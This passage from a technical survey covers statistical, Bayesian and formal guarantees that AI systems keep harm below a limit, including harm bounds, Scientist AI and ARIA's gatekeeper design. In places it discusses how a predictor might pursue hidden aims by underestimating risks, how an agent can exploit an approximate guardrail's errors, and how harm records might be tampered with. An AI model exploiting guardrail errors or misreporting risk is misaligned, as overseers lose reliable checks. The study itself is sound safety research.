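The result also does not identify the sites where the system would fail, and they may have something in common, such as serving mostly elderly patients. Nor does it limit the harm rate at those sites. If the rate is 1% at 95% of equally large sites and 100% at the rest, the overall rate is about 6%. Showing that at most 1% of sites fail requires testing 299 sites and finding no failures, and even then the guarantee does not protect patients at the sites that do fail.

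Each site also needs its own test. Showing with 95% confidence that a site's harm rate is below 1% takes 300 cases without harm, or 17,700 across 59 sites. A site with a harm rate slightly above 1% still has nearly a 5% chance of passing, so the guarantee is strictly about how many sites would fail this test.

### Operational design domains

Engineers can also limit the deployment distribution by restricting the conditions in which a system is used. An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which an automated driving system is meant to function, such as dry roads in daylight. A company that has tested its system only in those conditions can prevent it from operating in any others.

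The mix of conditions inside the domain can still change, for example if a car tested in rain 10% of the time moves to a city where it drives in rain 50% of the time. As with other groups named in advance, if the harm rate is below ε in each condition, it is below ε for every mix of them.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a way to maintain such guarantees during use. They divide the domain into situations, each a combination of conditions such as "foggy, at dawn or dusk". For each situation, they keep a count of successes and failures, and an estimate with an explicit measure of uncertainty. When the current situation is uncertain, they divide each new observation among the possible situations. They combine the estimates with how often each situation occurs to get an overall figure.

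They applied this to a neural network that detects objects in images from car cameras. The network found 65.3% of the people in the validation images overall, and 65.0% in clear daylight. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found only 5 of 22, and they estimate its detection rate in that situation at 25%. This weakness barely affects the overall figure, because only 22 of the 24,650 people appeared in those conditions.

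The small number also means that the true rate in fog is very uncertain. A standard 95% interval for 5 out of 22 is about 8% to 45%. This assumes that the detections are independent, which may not be true because several people may appear in the same image. There was only one example of a truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. The 33% estimate for that situation comes mostly from the starting assumption of 50%. Engineers can use such estimates to decide where to test next or which conditions to exclude, but the estimates are not proven bounds.

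Herd and colleagues acknowledge that the number of situations grows very quickly with the number of conditions. Twenty yes-or-no conditions produce about a million situations, and 300 clean tests for each would take over 300 million tests. They also assume that the failure rate is constant within each situation, but failures may cluster among people in dark clothing at night. The method also has no category for conditions that nobody anticipated.

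A car can partly check during use whether it is inside its domain. A sensor can detect rain, and a map can show the type of road. But the car can check only the conditions that someone wrote down, and it may misread them. When Herd and colleagues deliberately filed some of the clear-daylight results under fog, the estimate for fog rose noticeably because there was little real data to correct it.

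### What unlabelled data cannot show

Once a system is in use, inputs are usually plentiful and cheap, while outcomes are slow or expensive to obtain. As in domain adaptation, inputs alone can reveal a new mix of patients but not a change in how patients react. Most of the sets above limit both kinds of change.

In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) work out how many labelled examples this requires. They study classifiers that return a set of possible answers. For each class, or possible true answer, the set must contain that class with probability at least 1 − ε when it is the right answer. The hospital's two classes would be the patients the drug would harm and those it would not.

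Their impossibility proof compares two worlds with identical inputs. Suppose the model rates some of the new clinic's patients high-risk and others low-risk. In one world, all the harm falls on the high-risk patients, while in the other, some of it falls on the low-risk ones. A method without outcome data must flag the same patients in both worlds. To be valid in the second, it has to flag many low-risk patients, which is needlessly cautious in the first.

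Han and colleagues also tested thresholds set on old data under real shifts. They compared a single threshold for all classes with a separate one for each class, aiming in both cases for prediction sets that include the right answer 90% of the time. The table shows how often the sets included it.

| Shift | Classes | Overall, one threshold | Worst class, one threshold | Worst class, separate thresholds |
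|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human actions, new people | 60 | 88.1% | 69.9% | 77.2% |
| Human actions, new camera angle | 60 | 92.4% | 80.3% | 87.5% |
| Human actions, different dataset and sensors | 5 | 50.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Photographs, corrupted | 100 | 83.8% | 38.7% | 66.9% |
| Clip art to photographs | 65 | 98.1% | 19.2% | 86.4% |
| Sketches to photographs | 345 | 97.2% | 45.6% | 61.7% |

A good overall figure did not guarantee a good figure for every class. In the move from clip art to photographs, the sets included the correct class 98% of the time overall but only 19% of the time for the worst class. Separate thresholds nearly solved the problem there but made no real difference when the sensors changed. It was impossible to tell from the old thresholds alone whether separate ones would help.

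Some assumptions make labels unnecessary, including covariate shift with known ratios, and label shift, in which classes become more or less common but each class looks the same as before. Without a link of this kind, the remedy is to label a sample of cases from deployment. Han and colleagues calculate how many labels each class needs before its threshold can be finite:

> (1 − ε)ᵐ ≤ δ / (2K)

Here m is the number of labels per class and K is the number of classes. With 60 classes, ε = 10% and δ = 5%, m is 74, or 4,440 labels in total. At ε = 1%, m is 775, or 46,500 in total. These are the minimum numbers of labels for finite thresholds, and thresholds set with so few labels are very cautious. In one experiment with 79 labels per class, the sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary calibration, which used the same labels but lacks the high-confidence guarantee. With 149 labels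 per class, they were 2.25 times as large. The number of labels must grow with the inverse square of the distance allowed between the thresholds and their ideal values. Han and colleagues prove that no method using fixed numbers of labels per class can improve on this rate.

Rare classes increase the number of labels needed, because most randomly chosen cases belong to other classes. One simulation had 345 classes, with some classes ten times as common as others. The number of labels drawn would have given every class its minimum if the classes had been equally common, but on average 59% of the thresholds were still infinite.

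In the hospital example, harmed patients are the rare class. With two classes, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the formula requires 437 harmed patients from the new clinic. If a dose harms one patient in a thousand, the hospital would have to follow about 437,000 treated patients to find that many. Records of the same doses from before the clinic used the system could supply some of these cases, provided that the clinic's patients have not changed since. Otherwise, hundreds of people would have to be harmed before the system could learn to recognise harm this reliably.

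## Bounding harm with Bayesian beliefs about the world

The guarantees for limited changes require a designer to choose a set of possible distributions and treat them all alike. A Bayesian system instead weights each possible description of the world and adjusts the weights as evidence arrives. Bengio and colleagues use these weights to bound the true probability that an action will cause harm in a given context, without knowing which description is true.

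They call each description a theory. A theory gives a probability for everything the system might observe, and a probability of harm for every action in every context. The prior is a theory's weight before the system has any data, and the posterior is its weight afterwards:

> posterior weight ∝ prior weight × probability of the data under the theory

Suppose the hospital considers two theories about its altered tablets. The tablets injure 0.1% of the people who take them under the first theory and 20% under the second. The hospital gives the second theory a prior probability of 10%. It then runs a trial in which 20 patients take the tablets and nobody is injured. The probability of this result is 98% under the first theory and 1.2% under the second, so the second theory's posterior probability falls to about 0.13%.

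### The most alarming plausible theory

Bengio and colleagues illustrate their idea with a committee of wise people. The members' theories fit the data equally well, and one is correct, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of a risk, it may approve a dangerous action when the correct member is in the minority. If it uses the highest estimate, it cannot underestimate the risk, because that estimate is at least as high as the correct member's.

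Suppose three theories have posteriors of 90%, 9% and 1%, and predict that a dose carries a risk of 0.1%, 1% and 30% respectively. The weighted average risk is 0.48%, which would pass a 1% limit. If the third theory is true, the real risk is more than 60 times that average. But a system that always used the most alarming theory would hardly ever act, since some theory predicts disaster from almost any action. The system therefore has to discard implausible theories while keeping the true one.

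This is easiest when the observations are independent draws from one distribution. Suppose the theories are countable (they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), no two predict the same distribution of observations, and the true theory has a prior weight above zero. A theorem that Doob published in 1949 then implies that the true theory's posterior approaches 100% as data accumulate, so from some point on it is the most probable theory.

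To get a bound for a given action, Bengio and colleagues pick the theory with the highest product of posterior and predicted harm. If this cautious theory has posterior p and predicts harm with probability h, and the true theory has p* and h*, then

> p × h ≥ p* × h*

Once the true theory is the most probable, p is no greater than p*, so h must be at least h*. The cautious theory's estimate is then an upper bound on the true risk.

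The theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed to reach that point. Suppose a dose harms 2% of patients, and a rival theory that puts the figure at 1% starts with 100 times the prior weight of the true theory. The rival has the larger product of posterior and harm probability until its posterior falls below twice that of the true theory, which takes roughly 1,000 patients. Until then, the supposed bound is 1%, half the true risk.

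### A bound without independent data

For their main result, Bengio and colleagues drop the assumption that observations are independent. A theory is a probability distribution over whole sequences of observations, so it can describe a population that ages, a drug that changes on a particular date, or data that depend on the system's own earlier actions. The true theory's posterior probability may never approach 100%, because another theory may make the same predictions forever, but it is unlikely to fall far below its prior probability.

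The proof follows the inverse of the true theory's posterior. Suppose the posterior is 10%, so the inverse is 10. The true theory gives the next patient a 20% chance of harm, while the weighted average over all theories is 4%. If harm occurs, the posterior rises to 10% × 20/4 = 50%, and the inverse falls to 2. If not, the posterior falls to 10% × 80/96 = 8.3%, and the inverse rises to 12. Since harm really does occur 20% of the time, the expected inverse is

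> 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 12 = 10

which is exactly where it started. The same cancellation happens in general. An outcome z multiplies the inverse by m(z)/p(z), where p(z) is its probability under the true theory and m(z) the weighted average over all theories. Because z occurs with probability p(z), the expected multiplier is the sum of m(z) over the outcomes that can occur, which is at most 1. A quantity that never rises on average is called a supermartingale.

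Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price. An investor buys at the start and sells if the price ever reaches 20 times what they paid. If the price never rises on average, this plan cannot make an expected profit, so the chance of ever reaching that price is at most one in 20. This is Ville's inequality. For the inverse posterior, it means that with probability at least 1 − δ,

> the true theory's posterior never falls below δ × w

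where w is its prior weight. In general this cannot be improved. Bengio and colleagues construct a case in which the first observation has probability δ under the true theory and is certain under a rival, and both theories agree about everything afterwards. With probability δ, the true theory's posterior drops to about δ × w (if w is small) and stays there.

The system can now discard theories safely. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a share α of the combined posterior of that theory and all the more probable ones. Any theory with a posterior of at least α passes this test, because the combined posterior cannot exceed 100%. If α is below δ × w, the true theory therefore stays in the plausible set forever, with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it does,

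> true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory in the plausible set

The guarantee covers every context at once because it can fail only if the true theory drops out of the set, which depends on the data and not on the context. Even an adversary who chooses the next context after studying the system cannot make the guarantee more likely to fail.

### What a small prior weight costs

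With w = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the cutoff α must be below 0.0005. Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker bound that needs no plausible set. This bound is the highest product of any theory's posterior and predicted risk of harm, divided by δ × w, which here means multiplied by 2,000. If a theory with a posterior of 50% predicts a risk of 0.1%, the bound is already 100%. For a bound of 1%, a theory with nearly all the posterior weight would have to predict a risk below five in a million. With the plausible set, the theory with the 50% posterior contributes only its own estimate of 0.1%, and the bound depends on which other theories remain in the set.

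Nobody knows w, so the designer picks α, and the guarantee holds if the true theory has a prior weight above α/δ. At these settings α/δ is 1%, and fewer than 100 theories can each have a weight above that. If the system considers 100 or more theories, the designer must lower α or accept that the guarantee doesn't cover some of them.

A common choice of prior halves a theory's weight for every extra bit needed to write it down. A true theory of the world that takes 100 bits then has a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Even 100 bits is a very short description, about 12 characters of text. For δ = 0.05, α must be below 4 × 10⁻³², and the weaker bound multiplies everything by 2.5 × 10³¹.

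Data can still exclude many alarming theories at this cutoff, because each harmless dose multiplies their weight by a number less than one. Suppose most of the weight is on theories in which the tablets harm 0.1% of patients. About 300 harmless doses will then exclude a theory with a 20% harm rate, even if its prior weight was one in 1,000.

But as with Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, no amount of data can rule out a theory that matches the truth so far and predicts disaster next time. If the exception takes k extra bits to describe, the rival theory's weight stays at 2⁻ᵏ times that of the true theory. With w = 0.01, the plausible set may have to include exceptions of up to about 11 bits. With w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, it may have to include exceptions of up to 104 bits, which is longer than the true theory. For almost any action, these probably include an exception that predicts disaster, and the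 bound is then close to 100%.

The example of the altered tablets shows why this bound is consistent with the impossibility results. Before anyone takes the new tablets, the safe world and the harmful world predict the same evidence, so their relative weights stay the same as in the prior. If the harmful world has a prior weight of 2%, it remains plausible and the guardrail blocks the tablets. If its weight is one in a million and α is 0.0005, the system may hand them out, but the guarantee doesn't cover that world. The Bayesian bound holds in every world with enough prior weight, but the system has to refuse more actions to cover each of those worlds.

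### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a small problem in which a computer can calculate every posterior exactly. An agent chooses repeatedly among ten slot-machine arms, each described by ten random yes-or-no features. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features count toward the reward, and an arm's average reward is the number of those features it has. Each reward also includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts by considering all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists equally likely.

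If a reward exceeds a certain limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The limit is the average reward expected from the best of ten arms, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. Bengio and colleagues chose this rule to imitate cases where profit conflicts with safety. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, and they ran 10,000 episodes at each setting.

A guardrail blocks any arm whose estimated chance of explosion is above a limit ε, and the episode ends if it blocks all ten. They compared four kinds:

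| Guardrail | How it estimates the risk | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Uses the true theory | Almost no deaths when ε is small, but many at ε = 10% |
| Average | Weighted average over all theories | No deaths when ε is small; frequent deaths at larger ε, generally with less reward than the cheating guardrail |
| Plausible set | Highest risk among plausible theories | Depends strongly on α |
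| Independent-data bound | Theory with the highest product of posterior and harm | About as cautious as the plausible set with a low α |

With α close to zero, the plausible-set guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few deaths and little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked very little, and the agent died often. The extra risk increased the reward up to a point, but at ε = 10% early deaths began to reduce it. At intermediate values of α, the guardrail performed much like the weighted average, sometimes with more reward and fewer deaths, sometimes with less reward and more deaths.

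The true list has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so a guarantee with δ = 5% requires α below about 0.00005. When α is above 1/1,024, the theorem guarantees nothing. In practice, the guardrail's estimates were at or above the true risk much more often than the theorem requires, but this average is misleading because a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the danger of arms with a true risk of 50%. Most of its overestimates were for safer arms, where they did little good.

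The experiment supports the mathematics but also shows how much the guarantee can reduce reward, even when the true theory is certain to be one of only 1,024 candidates.

### Is the true theory on the list?

Realizability is the assumption that the true theory has a prior weight above zero. Bengio describes this requirement as "a sufficiently broad prior". But spreading the prior over more theories leaves less weight for each one.

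If the true theory is not among those the system considers, the posterior may never settle. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, the data come from a fair coin, but the system considers only two biased ones. If these land heads 60% and 40% of the time, each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first coin by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, a typical surplus of 100 heads or tails gives odds of about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 in favour of one coin. The system is then almost certain of a false theory, and if the surplus later reverses, it becomes just as certain of the other one.

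With independent data, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth, if there is a closest one. But closeness is an average over observations, so the closest available theory can still be badly wrong about a context that occurs once in 10,000 cases.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains that, even without realizability, a Bayesian system predicts almost as well overall as the best theory it has. Suppose we treat the theories as experts and define loss as the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened. The system's total loss then exceeds that of any expert by at most ln(1/w), where w is that expert's prior weight. For w = 0.01 this is 4.6, however many observations there are. This bound on total loss doesn't bound the harm in any one context, since the best theory may be wrong there.

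Realizability is hardest to defend when the world contains other agents. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give the example of Alice and Bob, who play a game while trying to learn each other's strategy. Each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class, but a strategy that learns to do well against the whole class may be too complicated to belong to it. If Alice's strategy is in the class, Bob's may have to lie outside it, which would make Alice's assumption false. The grain of truth problem, which remains open, is to find a natural, general class that includes strategies that learn to do well against the whole class. A safety system that must predict people, institutions and other AI systems as complex as itself faces the same problem.

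Requiring a countable list of theories causes a smaller difficulty. If a harm rate can be any number from 0 to 1 and the prior spreads smoothly over that range, every exact value, including the true one, has a prior weight of zero. Designers could restrict the rates to a grid, such as multiples of 0.1%, but the true rate will usually lie between two grid points. Statisticians have shown that the posterior concentrates around the truth for smooth families of theories, but Bengio and colleagues do not turn these results into a harm bound.

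### Recording, computing and exploiting the estimate

The theorem assumes that harm is a well-defined yes-or-no event, but the system learns about harm from records. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories, one in which the variable H stands for harm that has occurred and another in which it stands for harm that somebody has recorded. The theories make the same predictions as long as the records are right, so correct records never change their relative weights. An unrecorded injury shifts weight to the second theory, and the system moves towards counting only recorded harm as harm.

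Their remedy is to prevent the first failure. If α is small enough, both theories will probably stay in the plausible set until the records first become inaccurate. If the first theory also counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block actions that would tamper with them. This does not protect against a clerical error, which can shift the weights without anyone taking a suspicious action.

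Computing exact posteriors is also infeasible for any realistic list of theories. Bengio and colleagues propose amortized inference, in which engineers train a neural network in advance to estimate the posterior quickly when the system needs it. They would find the cautious theory similarly, by sampling theories with a bias towards those that predict harm. However, they acknowledge that the plausible set is much harder to approximate than the posterior alone. The errors also tend to make the bound too low, which is the dangerous direction, because the bound is a maximum over plausible theories and missing some of them can only lower it. AISI lists a related open problem for networks of this kind, which is how to check that their samples match the intended distribution when it is hard to sample from directly.

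An exact bound would be safe against an agent that looks for loopholes, because it holds in every context. An approximate bound loses this protection. If the network wrongly approves one harmful action in 10,000, and the errors are independent, an agent that tries 10,000 such actions has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. Even an agent that intends no harm will tend to find the guardrail's mistakes if it searches for high-reward actions that pass the guardrail and harmful actions earn more reward.

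Bengio and colleagues present all these difficulties as open problems. They suggest using a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour to address overcaution, and keeping a distribution over interpretations of a safety rule written in ordinary language to address ambiguous instructions. They also hope to replace complete theories with partial ones, like the stories people tell about what might go wrong, which might not need any single theory to describe everything correctly. They ask how to correct conservatively for a learned estimator's errors but don't offer a method.

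### Theories that leave part of the world open

Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator who writes as Diffractor developed infra-Bayesianism, a framework that makes partial theories precise. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, with no weights assigned within the set. One hypothesis might be that a treatment works for at least 70% of patients each day. It can be true whether the daily rate is constant, follows the weather or depends on an adversary's plans. Realizability becomes a much weaker assumption, because the system needs only one true partial description among its hypotheses.

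*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that averages over uncertainties to which it can reasonably assign probabilities and assumes the worst case for the others, called Knightian uncertainty. The agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected value.

When evidence rules out some possible futures, the worst case may change, and the agent might then abandon a plan that was best at the start. To prevent this, the agent records the value that each distribution assigned to the excluded futures. If a distribution assigned a 50% chance to an outcome worth 10 points, and that outcome did not occur, the agent adds 5 points to that distribution's score from then on. With no Knightian uncertainty, the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

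Aryal and colleagues built the first working agent of this kind, for simple decision problems with a finite number of outcomes. In an environment with Knightian uncertainty, it had lower worst-case regret than classical agents. The researchers describe it as a proof of concept, and the environments are far simpler than a hospital.

Kosoy first proved performance guarantees for a class of such problems in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024). In each round the learner chooses an action, and an adversary then picks any outcome distribution that the true hypothesis allows. Suppose the true hypothesis is that treatment A works for at least 70% of patients and treatment B for at least 50%. The learner isn't given this hypothesis, but its long-run success rate must approach 70%, the best rate that someone who knew the hypothesis could guarantee. If B happens to work for 90% of patients every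 day, the performance guarantee doesn't require the learner to discover this.

Kosoy and Pathak show that a computer can achieve this quickly when the hypotheses are sets of linear equations relating actions to average outcomes. The learner's total shortfall over T rounds grows in proportion to √T, apart from logarithmic factors, and no learner can improve on that rate. Quadrupling T therefore roughly halves the average shortfall per round. They also prove that several small generalizations of this problem are NP-hard, so an efficient method for them is unlikely to exist.

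These results limit total regret, not the harm from each action. The first learning method that Kosoy and Pathak describe tries an action because it has no plausible guess about the outcome. Otherwise, it picks the action with the best guaranteed reward under a deliberately optimistic guess. That is a good way to learn, but a guardrail against irreversible harm would have to do the opposite. Infra-Bayesianism weakens the realizability assumption, but nobody has yet used it to replace the harm bound of Bengio and colleagues for a realistic system.

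### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Another worry is that the network estimating the risks might develop aims of its own and underestimate certain risks to achieve them. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that this is unlikely under a particular kind of training. Their design, called Scientist AI, is a predictor that approximates the Bayesian posterior given a fixed dataset. Two features are meant to keep it honest:

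- **Separating claims from facts.** The training data mark most text as something a person claimed, so the predictor learns to explain why people wrote it and not to imitate them.
- **Consequence-invariant training.** Training rewards the predictor for matching the posterior, and never for what happens after people receive its answers.

They define the second property formally through symmetries between equally probable futures. Suppose a marker moves left or right along a line, and the predictor's published forecasts influence each step. If left and right are otherwise equivalent, a consequence-invariant predictor that pulls the marker towards +10 from one side must pull it equally towards −10 from the other, so it cannot steer the marker to +10 from every starting point. The symmetry still allows it to steer the marker towards zero, which is equally far from +10 and −10.

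Code outside the predictor, called a guardrail, withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with giving no prediction. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm, so raising them by 0.7 roughly doubles a small risk. A predictor counts as dangerous if its deployment as a whole would raise the log-odds of that harm above a second limit, even with the guardrail in place.

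The main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

> P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues define R and C by sorting all possible predictors into narrow bands by training loss, which measures how far a predictor is from the posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the network is initialised at random. C is the largest factor by which training raises that share within a band. If R is 10⁻¹² and C is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion.

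The proof is short. Within each band, the dangerous share after training is at most C × R, so the average over all bands is also at most C × R. The only difficulty is showing that this product is small, and neither C nor R can be computed in practice.

For R, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot can gradually harm 100 users only if the guardrail misjudges 100 critical messages for each user. If 1% of predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call the numbers illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence.

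Without independence, the share could be far larger. The 10,000 messages are all of one type, so a single defect could make a network underestimate that type of harm every time. If one predictor in a million had such a defect, R would be at least 10⁻⁶. The same problem arose with separately written programs. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the sparsity could collapse if the harmful errors lie in directions in which the network can vary widely without changing its loss.

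The argument for a small C is that nothing about consequence-invariant training should make it favour dangerous predictors over others with the same loss. It could still favour them by accident, if they share some property that the training algorithm favours. Bengio and colleagues propose to test the argument by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. The test could refute the argument by finding many, but finding none would not prove it. Sampling randomly initialised networks provides little evidence about the loss bands where training ends, because such networks almost never have a loss as low as a trained one.

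### Safety relative to the posterior

The 2026 argument defines danger by the harm the posterior predicts, not the harm that occurs in the real world, so the theorem doesn't involve the deployment distribution. The posterior depends only on the prior and the fixed dataset, so its prediction for any question is already determined, even for situations unlike any in the data. The predictor has to match the posterior, and Bengio and colleagues say that more computation, not more data, brings it closer. They say this turns the usual problem of generalizing from training to deployment into "an optimization question".

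Even an honest predictor can then allow a disaster. Suppose the posterior gives the altered tablets a 0.1% chance of injuring everyone who takes them. An honest predictor reports 0.1%, and a guardrail with a 1% limit lets the tablets through. If they are in fact harmful, every patient who takes them is injured, even though the predictor did what the theorem requires. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes caused by a lack of data from their argument, and they treat whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards as a separate question.

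The posterior also averages over theories. In the earlier example with three theories, the average risk would be 0.48% even if the true theory put it at 30%. The 2024 bound was designed to catch that case by using the highest estimate from any plausible theory. It gives a stronger guarantee about the real world, but it requires the true theory to have a known minimum weight and makes the system more cautious. The 2026 theorem addresses a different failure, in which the predictor's output is less accurate than what it has learned would allow.

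The argument that the posterior is accurate about the real world again relies on realizability. Bengio and colleagues assume that the list includes at least one correct causal model, and defend this by allowing models of any length in mathematics, computer code and ordinary language. They also assume that every mechanism that will govern future events already governs some past event, and that the data eventually provide enough information about these mechanisms. Finally, they assume that the predictor's answers approach the posterior's for nearly all questions drawn from the deployment distribution, which still allows overconfident answers to rare questions.

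LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee". It also excludes deliberate misuse and the safety of larger systems that use the predictor to act. LawZero is the non-profit behind the project, and Bengio is its co-president and scientific director.

A simpler result in the same paper needs no assumption about C or R. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the posterior, and the deployed system becomes as safe as one that used the posterior. The result does require the guarded deployment of the posterior to stay within the limit on total harm, and checking each answer separately does not ensure that. If every release may raise the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the increases add up, 1,000 releases can raise a risk of one in a million to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues leave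 it to the designers of each concrete system to show how the limit on single answers controls the total.

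## Proofs of safety relative to a model of the world

The Bayesian harm bound has to allow for theories of the world that nobody has read. Engineers can instead write down one model of the world, ask experts to check it, and prove that a system is safe within that model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name Guaranteed Safe AI for a family of such approaches. Bengio co-authored the paper, which includes his Bayesian proposals in the family.

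A guaranteed safe system needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model takes a state of the world and an action, and returns the possible next states with their probabilities. The specification defines the quantity that matters for a given world model and AI system, such as the probability that somebody is harmed within a year. The verifier calculates this quantity, or an upper limit on it, and ideally produces a proof that others can check. If the result is low enough, the system can go into use.

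Without a world model, a verifier can check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. Such checks have been enough to prove that small changes to an image cannot alter a classifier's answer, but they cannot prove that a drug dose is safe, because that depends on what the drug does to the patient.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on six levels by how much safety they would provide if they worked. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect is at level 1, a causal model that experts have fully audited at level 3, and a model proven to follow from the laws of physics at level 4. Level 5 uses no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. When the specification concerns physical harm, the two-worlds argument counts against this requirement, and the system could hardly ever act. They also rank verifiers on 11 levels. A standard set of tests is at level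 2, and only the top three levels give strong guarantees.

### ARIA's gatekeeper

In Dalrymple's original plan for ARIA's programme, AI would do most of this work. Copies of a frontier model, limited to roughly human ability, would draft the world model from scientific papers, measurements and conversations with experts. Another copy would discuss risks and benefits with the people affected and turn their answers into a specification. People would review every change, much as programmers review each other's code.

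Engineers would then train another AI system, possibly far more capable than any person, to do the job, such as balancing an electricity grid. A separate model would search for a proof that this system meets the specification. A simple, formally verified program would check every step of the proof, so nobody would have to trust the model that found it. Dalrymple calls this arrangement a gatekeeper. The program would check only the proof, so the human reviewers would have to catch any error in the world model or the specification.

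Dalrymple's sample specification limits the probability of harm, compared with doing nothing, to 10⁻⁴. For this comparison, the world model has to supply two runs with the same weather, equipment failures and other chance events, one with the AI controller and one with a controller that does nothing.

Nobody can observe the same patient's outcomes both with and without the drug, so the model may have to include an untested assumption about how the two are related. In the earlier trial, 2% of patients came to harm with the drug and 2% without it. The drug meets the requirement under a model in which the same patients would come to harm either way.

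The requirement is very strict for large populations because it limits the chance that anyone is harmed. In a city of a million people with equal, independent risks, each person's risk could be at most about 10⁻¹⁰. But the requirement can also be far too lenient. If an electricity grid would collapse and harm everyone without a controller, nobody counts as harmed by the controller, however badly it performs.

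A proof can also cover a system whose main controller is too complex to verify. In one design that Dalrymple cites, a backup controller's only task is to return the system to a safe state. Before each action, a fast verifier checks that the backup could very probably still do this after the action. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over immediately, and the previous check has established that it can very probably recover. The proof works by induction from each step to the next.

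### Leaving probabilities as ranges

This kind of proof does not require specifying a deployment distribution. Dalrymple and colleagues allow the world model to return a set of distributions for the next state, and the bound must hold for the worst distribution in the set. Infra-Bayesianism treats Knightian uncertainty the same way.

Suppose an electricity grid is either normal or strained in any given hour. A normal grid becomes strained in the next hour with probability p, which is between 1% and 3%. A strained grid recovers with probability r, which is between 50% and 80%. Both depend on weather and demand in ways the engineers do not claim to know. If the chance that the grid is strained now is s, the chance that it is strained in the next hour is

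> s × (1 − r) + (1 − s) × p

The worst case is p = 3% and r = 50%, which gives 3% + 0.47 × s. If s is at most 5.66%, this is also at most 5.66%. A grid that starts normal therefore has at most a 5.7% chance of being strained in any given hour. This remains true if the probabilities change every hour, even if an adversary picks them from the ranges after watching the grid.

Suppose blackouts happen only when the grid is strained, and the chance of one in a strained hour is at most 0.1%. The risk of a blackout in any given hour is then at most 0.0057%, within a limit of 0.01%. Over a day, the hourly risks could add up to 0.14%, about 14 times that limit.

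The ranges make the bound more cautious. If the engineers knew that p was 1% and r was 80%, they could lower the 5.7% to 1.2%. The ranges also have to contain the true values. If a heatwave raises p to 10%, the grid may be strained 17% of the time, and the hourly blackout risk can exceed 10⁻⁴. The proof would still be valid, but it would no longer apply to the grid.

### Estimating the ranges from data

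Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) show in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* how to get such ranges from measurements. In one experiment, a neural network estimates a simulated car's position from noisy images, and a controller uses the estimate to drive the car up a hill. Nobody can write down the distribution of images, so the researchers measured how often the network made errors of each size.

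They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 1,008 tiles, collected 100 position estimates in each tile, and sorted the errors into 11 sizes. They then used the exact binomial method to calculate a confidence interval for the probability of each error size in each tile. At their 95% setting, the interval for an error that occurs once in 100 estimates runs from about 0.002% to 8%.

A program called a model checker then uses these ranges to find the lowest possible probability that the car reaches the top within 200 steps. That probability was 99.91% for two starting points, but at both the car was already near the top and moving towards it at or close to full speed.

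The published procedure divides the 5% chance of a wrong range among the 11 error sizes in a tile, but not among the 1,008 tiles. The 95% confidence therefore applies to each tile separately, but the proof holds only if all the ranges are right at once. Dividing the 5% among all the tiles as well would raise the upper end of the range in the example from 8% to about 15%.

Peper and colleagues also tested a simulated agent that crosses a room towards a target whose position it can only estimate. They proved that an agent starting from the far corner succeeds at least 69% of the time. When they ran the agent 1,000 times under the same conditions, it always succeeded, which supports a lower bound of 99.5% without a model. The model's advantage is that engineers can reuse its ranges to check other starting points and requirements.

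Part of the gap comes from dividing the room into squares, because the proof has to allow for every position within a square. In a separate comparison, the proven success rate rose from 3.6% with squares one unit wide to 99.98% with squares half a unit wide. The main results also used half-unit squares, but their proven rates were only 69% to 84%, depending on the starting point.

Peper and colleagues collect data in a new environment before deployment to check whether the model still applies there. For each square, they calculate the Bayesian probability that the new error rates lie within the old ranges, then take the median over all squares. When nothing had changed, the median was between 65% and 78%. When they added a large bias to the agent's estimates, it fell to zero. Rejecting these environments was correct, because the agent's success rate had fallen from 100% to about 50% or less.

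These were easy cases, because Peper and colleagues excluded smaller biases for which they could not determine conclusively whether the model still applied. The median can also hide a serious problem, because it can be 78% even if the new error rates are certain to fall outside the ranges in some squares, which the agent may have to cross. The lowest value over all squares would be the safe choice, but Peper and colleagues found it too sensitive to squares with little data.

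### Does the model cover the world?

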